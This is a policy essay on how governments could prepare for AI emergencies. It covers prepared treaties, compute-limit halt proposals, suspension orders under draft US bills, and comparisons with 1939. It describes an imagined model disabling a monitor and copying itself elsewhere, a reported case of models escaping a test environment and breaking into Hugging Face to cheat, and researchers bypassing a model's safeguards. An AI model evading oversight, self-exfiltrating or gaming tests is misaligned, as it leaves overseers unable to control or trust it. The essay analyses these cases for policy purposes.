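Wilkinson and colleagues expect little binding international agreement on AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They want states to prepare a treaty now so that negotiators don't have to start from nothing. Governments would settle its scope, main duties and wording in advance, and leave arguments about enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until later. The treaty would come in separate parts so that governments could adopt the ones that suited the crisis.

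It would also contain "red lines", meaning agreed descriptions of unacceptable AI risks. Crossing one would trigger a set response, such as reporting a threat if someone used AI to design a biological weapon. At home, AI safety institutes would have a formal role in crises, with triggers defined beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend emergency lines between governments, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

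All this would mainly shorten the stage of reaching agreement with other states. The Chernobyl conventions support the idea, since negotiators could build on existing guidelines. Wilkinson and colleagues give a less encouraging example. They credit a prepared American draft with speeding up the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. But the United States, Canada and Mexico first proposed such an amendment in 2010. The draft saved time once countries wanted an agreement, but they took six years to reach that point.

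Postponing the hardest questions is risky too. Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement postponed the rules for sharing pathogen samples, and the agreement still cannot take effect. The hardest question for a halt to frontier AI is how each side would check that the other had stopped, and a crisis would leave less time to answer it. A prepared agreement to report incidents or keep a hotline open largely avoids the problem of checking, so it is more likely to work than a prepared ban.

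### What the preparations could save together

The invented timetable from earlier shows why these three approaches need to be combined. In that example, the government had 180 days to act and needed 330. Suppose that better capacity halves recognition time and cuts implementation to 30 days, and that a prepared agreement cuts international talks to 20 days. The table shows the number of days for each stage.

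| Preparation | Recognition | Authorisation | Implementation | Agreement with other states | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 330 |
| Standby powers only | 60 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 220 |
| Capacity only | 30 | 120 | 30 | 60 | 240 |
| Prepared agreement only | 60 | 120 | 90 | 20 | 290 |
| All three | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 90 |

On these figures, no single preparation is enough, but all three together leave 90 days to spare. If faster AI research halved the lead time to 90 days, even a fully prepared government would have no time to spare. The time saved in the international talks is the least certain, because a prepared text saves no time if a necessary state refuses to sign it.

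### Halting the technology first

Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence don't want to depend on margins like these. If states stop development before anyone builds a dangerous system, they gain lead time, and no government has to respond within weeks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, has drafted such a treaty. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times as many, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

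MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, to stop countries from training models in secret. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Members could respond to serious violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force, even against countries that have not joined.

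ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a 20-year halt to the development of superintelligence in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. National regulators would license developers, an international commission would limit computing power, and a tribunal would hear disputes. Member countries would share the benefits of a joint research laboratory, giving them a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did. The group has also drafted a UK ban, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would apply to Google DeepMind's researchers in London but not stop developers in the United States or China.

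Verification looks more promising than it did for atomic energy in 1946. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Rivals can also agree to let each other inspect sensitive sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987.

But limits on computing power go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the California legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A treaty would therefore have to let its members lower the limits quickly, as the Montreal Protocol does.

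The political assumptions are much harder to meet. A treaty needs both the United States and China to prefer a mutual halt to a race, and in 1946 the Soviet Union preferred the race. Winter and Bullock think such a treaty has "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". They also think it would be bad policy, partly because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. The point about authoritarian states is a stronger argument against democracies stopping alone than against a treaty that China had joined and others could verify.

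Even the modest Chernobyl conventions took five months to adopt, and governments that wait for an AI disaster before negotiating a halt will probably need much longer. A halt would also need trained inspectors and national laws that let them in, so its supporters have reason to back the more modest proposals.

### A suspension order from evidence to expiry

In June 2026 the US government got a frontier model taken offline within hours, using a law written for another purpose. According to Spencer Fane, Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or another model, Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users'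 nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The controls lasted almost 20 days. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated, and Anthropic's own tests found that less capable models could do the same thing. Anthropic added a new filter and promised the government early access to future models, and the government then lifted the controls. It reserved the right to reimpose them but did not set out criteria for doing so.

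The government acted as fast as advocates of standby powers want, but without a defined trigger or an expiry date. To see how a purpose-built law might work, suppose an AI company is using an unreleased model for its own research. On day 0, engineers discover that the model has switched off a monitoring tool and copied itself to a rented computer elsewhere. They delete the copy but can't be sure it was the only one.

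This evidence has to reach the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to their records. A verifier that decided a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. But the 72 hours start when the verifier reaches that conclusion, which could be weeks after the discovery. In this example, the verifier takes six days to decide and three more to refer the case, so the Secretary receives the referral on day 9.

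*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would leave less to judgement. A developer would have to explain why a model did not threaten national security before releasing it, then notify the government within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened a claim in that explanation. If the same rule covered internal use, and the company had claimed that its model could not copy itself, officials would hear about the copy on day 1.

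The government then has to decide whether the situation meets the trigger. Suppose the law allowed action against a "serious and immediate danger" without further detail. The company's lawyers would argue that nobody had been hurt and the known copy was gone. Officials could not prove that a second copy existed, so they might wait for signs of harm, and by then it could be too late.

The vague wording encourages cautious ministers to delay, and it would also let an unscrupulous minister suspend a harmless model. "Serious" does not specify how much harm or to whom, so the minister could apply it to a chatbot that embarrassed the government before an election.

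The FRONTIER Act is more exact about how serious the danger must be. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. But the Act defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so the company and the government could still argue about timing.

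Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), mostly lists things an AI system must already have done, such as interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). The list also covers disobeying instructions in "another high-stakes context", which could mean almost anything. The imaginary model's behaviour would probably qualify immediately, although the company would have up to 15 days to report it. But the government could not act on a clear warning before an incident.

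A real incident shows how much the wording matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could have claimed that exclusion, and the government could have replied that the test was no longer controlled once the models got out. The break-in alone would probably not have met the FRONTIER Act's trigger unless officials expected far greater harm to follow.

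A better trigger would combine an observable event with a rule about who has to prove what. For instance, the government could suspend a model that had copied itself without permission if its developer could not show within 48 hours that no copies remained. The developer would bear the burden of proof because it has most of the information.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence but, if time allowed, would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In the example, the order comes on day 11. Leaving the decision to one official is quick, but a president who wanted to protect or punish the company would have only one person to pressure.

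The company then has to carry out the order. The Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems. After an order, the companies would have to preserve evidence and notify users where practicable, and officials would check compliance. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June, and notice matters because a hospital may depend on the model.

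Neither bill would find a second copy on somebody else's computer. The government would need a plan for doing that and people to carry it out. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* warns that no US federal plan covers what to do when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

The company can contest the order while the model stays off. The FRONTIER Act provides a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, followed by court review. People detained under Britain's Regulation 18B had much weaker protection. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the company would have to go to court.

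The FRONTIER Act's provisional order expires after 45 days, on day 56. A final order can then last another 90 days, to day 146, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Keeping the model suspended for a year would take three renewals. Congress would receive reports but would not have to vote, so the Secretary could renew the order without its approval, as presidents do with national emergencies. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date.

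### Could fear of AI make emergency powers normal?

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. This objection is hard to dismiss because many AI standby powers are meant to be used before harm occurs, and there will always be a newer model to worry about.

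American experience gives him some support. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many US emergency powers have become nearly unlimited (Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), Goitein finds surprisingly little abuse before 2019. Apart from economic sanctions, presidents had declared only five emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. That restraint had been voluntary for four decades, and President Trump abandoned it under the same statute.

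The usual reply is that legislators can limit emergency powers better if they write them in calm conditions. Frazier (2024) had himself made a similar point in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, urging scholars to work out the meaning of state constitutions' emergency provisions before a calamity. The June 2026 shutdown is strong evidence for this reply. The government took emergency action without an AI emergency law, using export controls with fewer safeguards than either bill would provide. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, complains more generally that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

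A new law would limit officials only if they couldn't get around it. During Covid, British ministers got around the Civil Contingencies Act by using other laws. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still restrict a model for a different stated reason, such as export control.

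Drafting in calm conditions isn't enough either. British officials drafted the sweeping 1939 powers in peacetime, but the time limit came from opposition leaders during the crisis. Parliament also debated the much tighter Civil Contingencies Act in peacetime. So who takes part in the drafting may matter more than when it happens.

The Cato Institute wants a president's emergency declarations to expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, with a new vote every year after that. Under this rule, the imaginary suspension order would lapse unless Congress approved it by day 31. The rule would guard against abuse, but a gridlocked Congress could end a justified suspension by doing nothing.

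### How far the comparison with 1939 holds

People who expect governments to act in time often compare AI with the Second World War. According to the New Republic article on why presidents should be ready to defy the courts over AI, "it is already 1939". Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb project to argue that the US government will not leave superintelligence to start-ups. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he writes.

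By August 1939, the German threat was far more visible than the AI threat is now. Germany had already taken Austria and most of the Czech lands. The AI incidents of 2026 made the news, but they caused little damage, and the catastrophe that people fear is still a prediction. The mid-1930s may be a better comparison, because war with Germany was also a prediction then, and Britain prepared for it slowly.

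Experts in 1939 also agreed more about the threat they faced, or at least agreed that Germany was dangerous. AI researchers disagree about whether losing control of AI would be catastrophic and how soon it might happen. Even Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare on a huge scale, are not convinced that the risks of transformative AI outweigh the benefits.

But experts can agree and be wrong. In 1937 British planners expected German bombing to kill about 600,000 people in the first sixty days of a war. It killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War. Fear of air attack was also Hoare's main argument for taking powers early.

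Mobilising for war burdens almost everyone through taxes, rationing and conscription, but it gives industry plenty of work, as it did American carmakers. A halt to frontier AI would take away the leading companies' most valuable work without replacing it, so they would have more reason to resist. But there are few of them, and a government could compensate them, as Germany eventually did with its nuclear companies.

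In 1939 most of the factories Britain needed were in Britain and British-owned. Today Britain hosts a lot of computing equipment, but foreign companies own and run most of it. Amro Awad, an engineer quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026), warns that those companies or their governments could make the servers unusable by restricting access. When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut down its two models in June, British users also lost access to them, and British ministers had no say.

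The comparison is weakest on the role of rivals. Britain could build aircraft without Germany's cooperation, and German production gave it more reason to do so. But a country that stops developing AI gains much less if its rivals continue. The wartime production record is therefore a better precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposal, a government project to build superintelligence first, than for a halt.

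Civil defence is an easier wartime measure to copy. Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends that the United States learn from Sweden and Taiwan by training volunteers and building local stockpiles for large cyberattacks and other emergencies. These preparations would reduce the damage from an attack the government failed to stop, and would not need any other country's consent.

Climate campaigners had already argued over the same wartime comparison. In 2013 Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf studied how several countries reorganised their economies during the war, to help plan for a climate disaster that might shock governments into acting quickly. They found useful lessons in how wartime governments raised money and moved workers into new jobs, but thought the model had severe limits because those governments had often bypassed democratic processes.

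Johannes Kester and Benjamin Sovacool replied in 2017 that studies of this kind neglected how governments had won public support for the war effort. They also pointed out that climate change has no enemy comparable to Nazi Germany, and that talk of war could have unintended effects. For AI, the obvious risk is that such talk leads people to see China as the enemy, when a halt would require China's cooperation.

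No country has yet mobilised against climate change as it would for a war, even after declaring an emergency. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and eight weeks later Britain had a legally binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. Ministers could set the target that quickly because the Climate Change Act of 2008 let them change the existing one by order, with Parliament's approval. But they did not ration fuel or convert factories.
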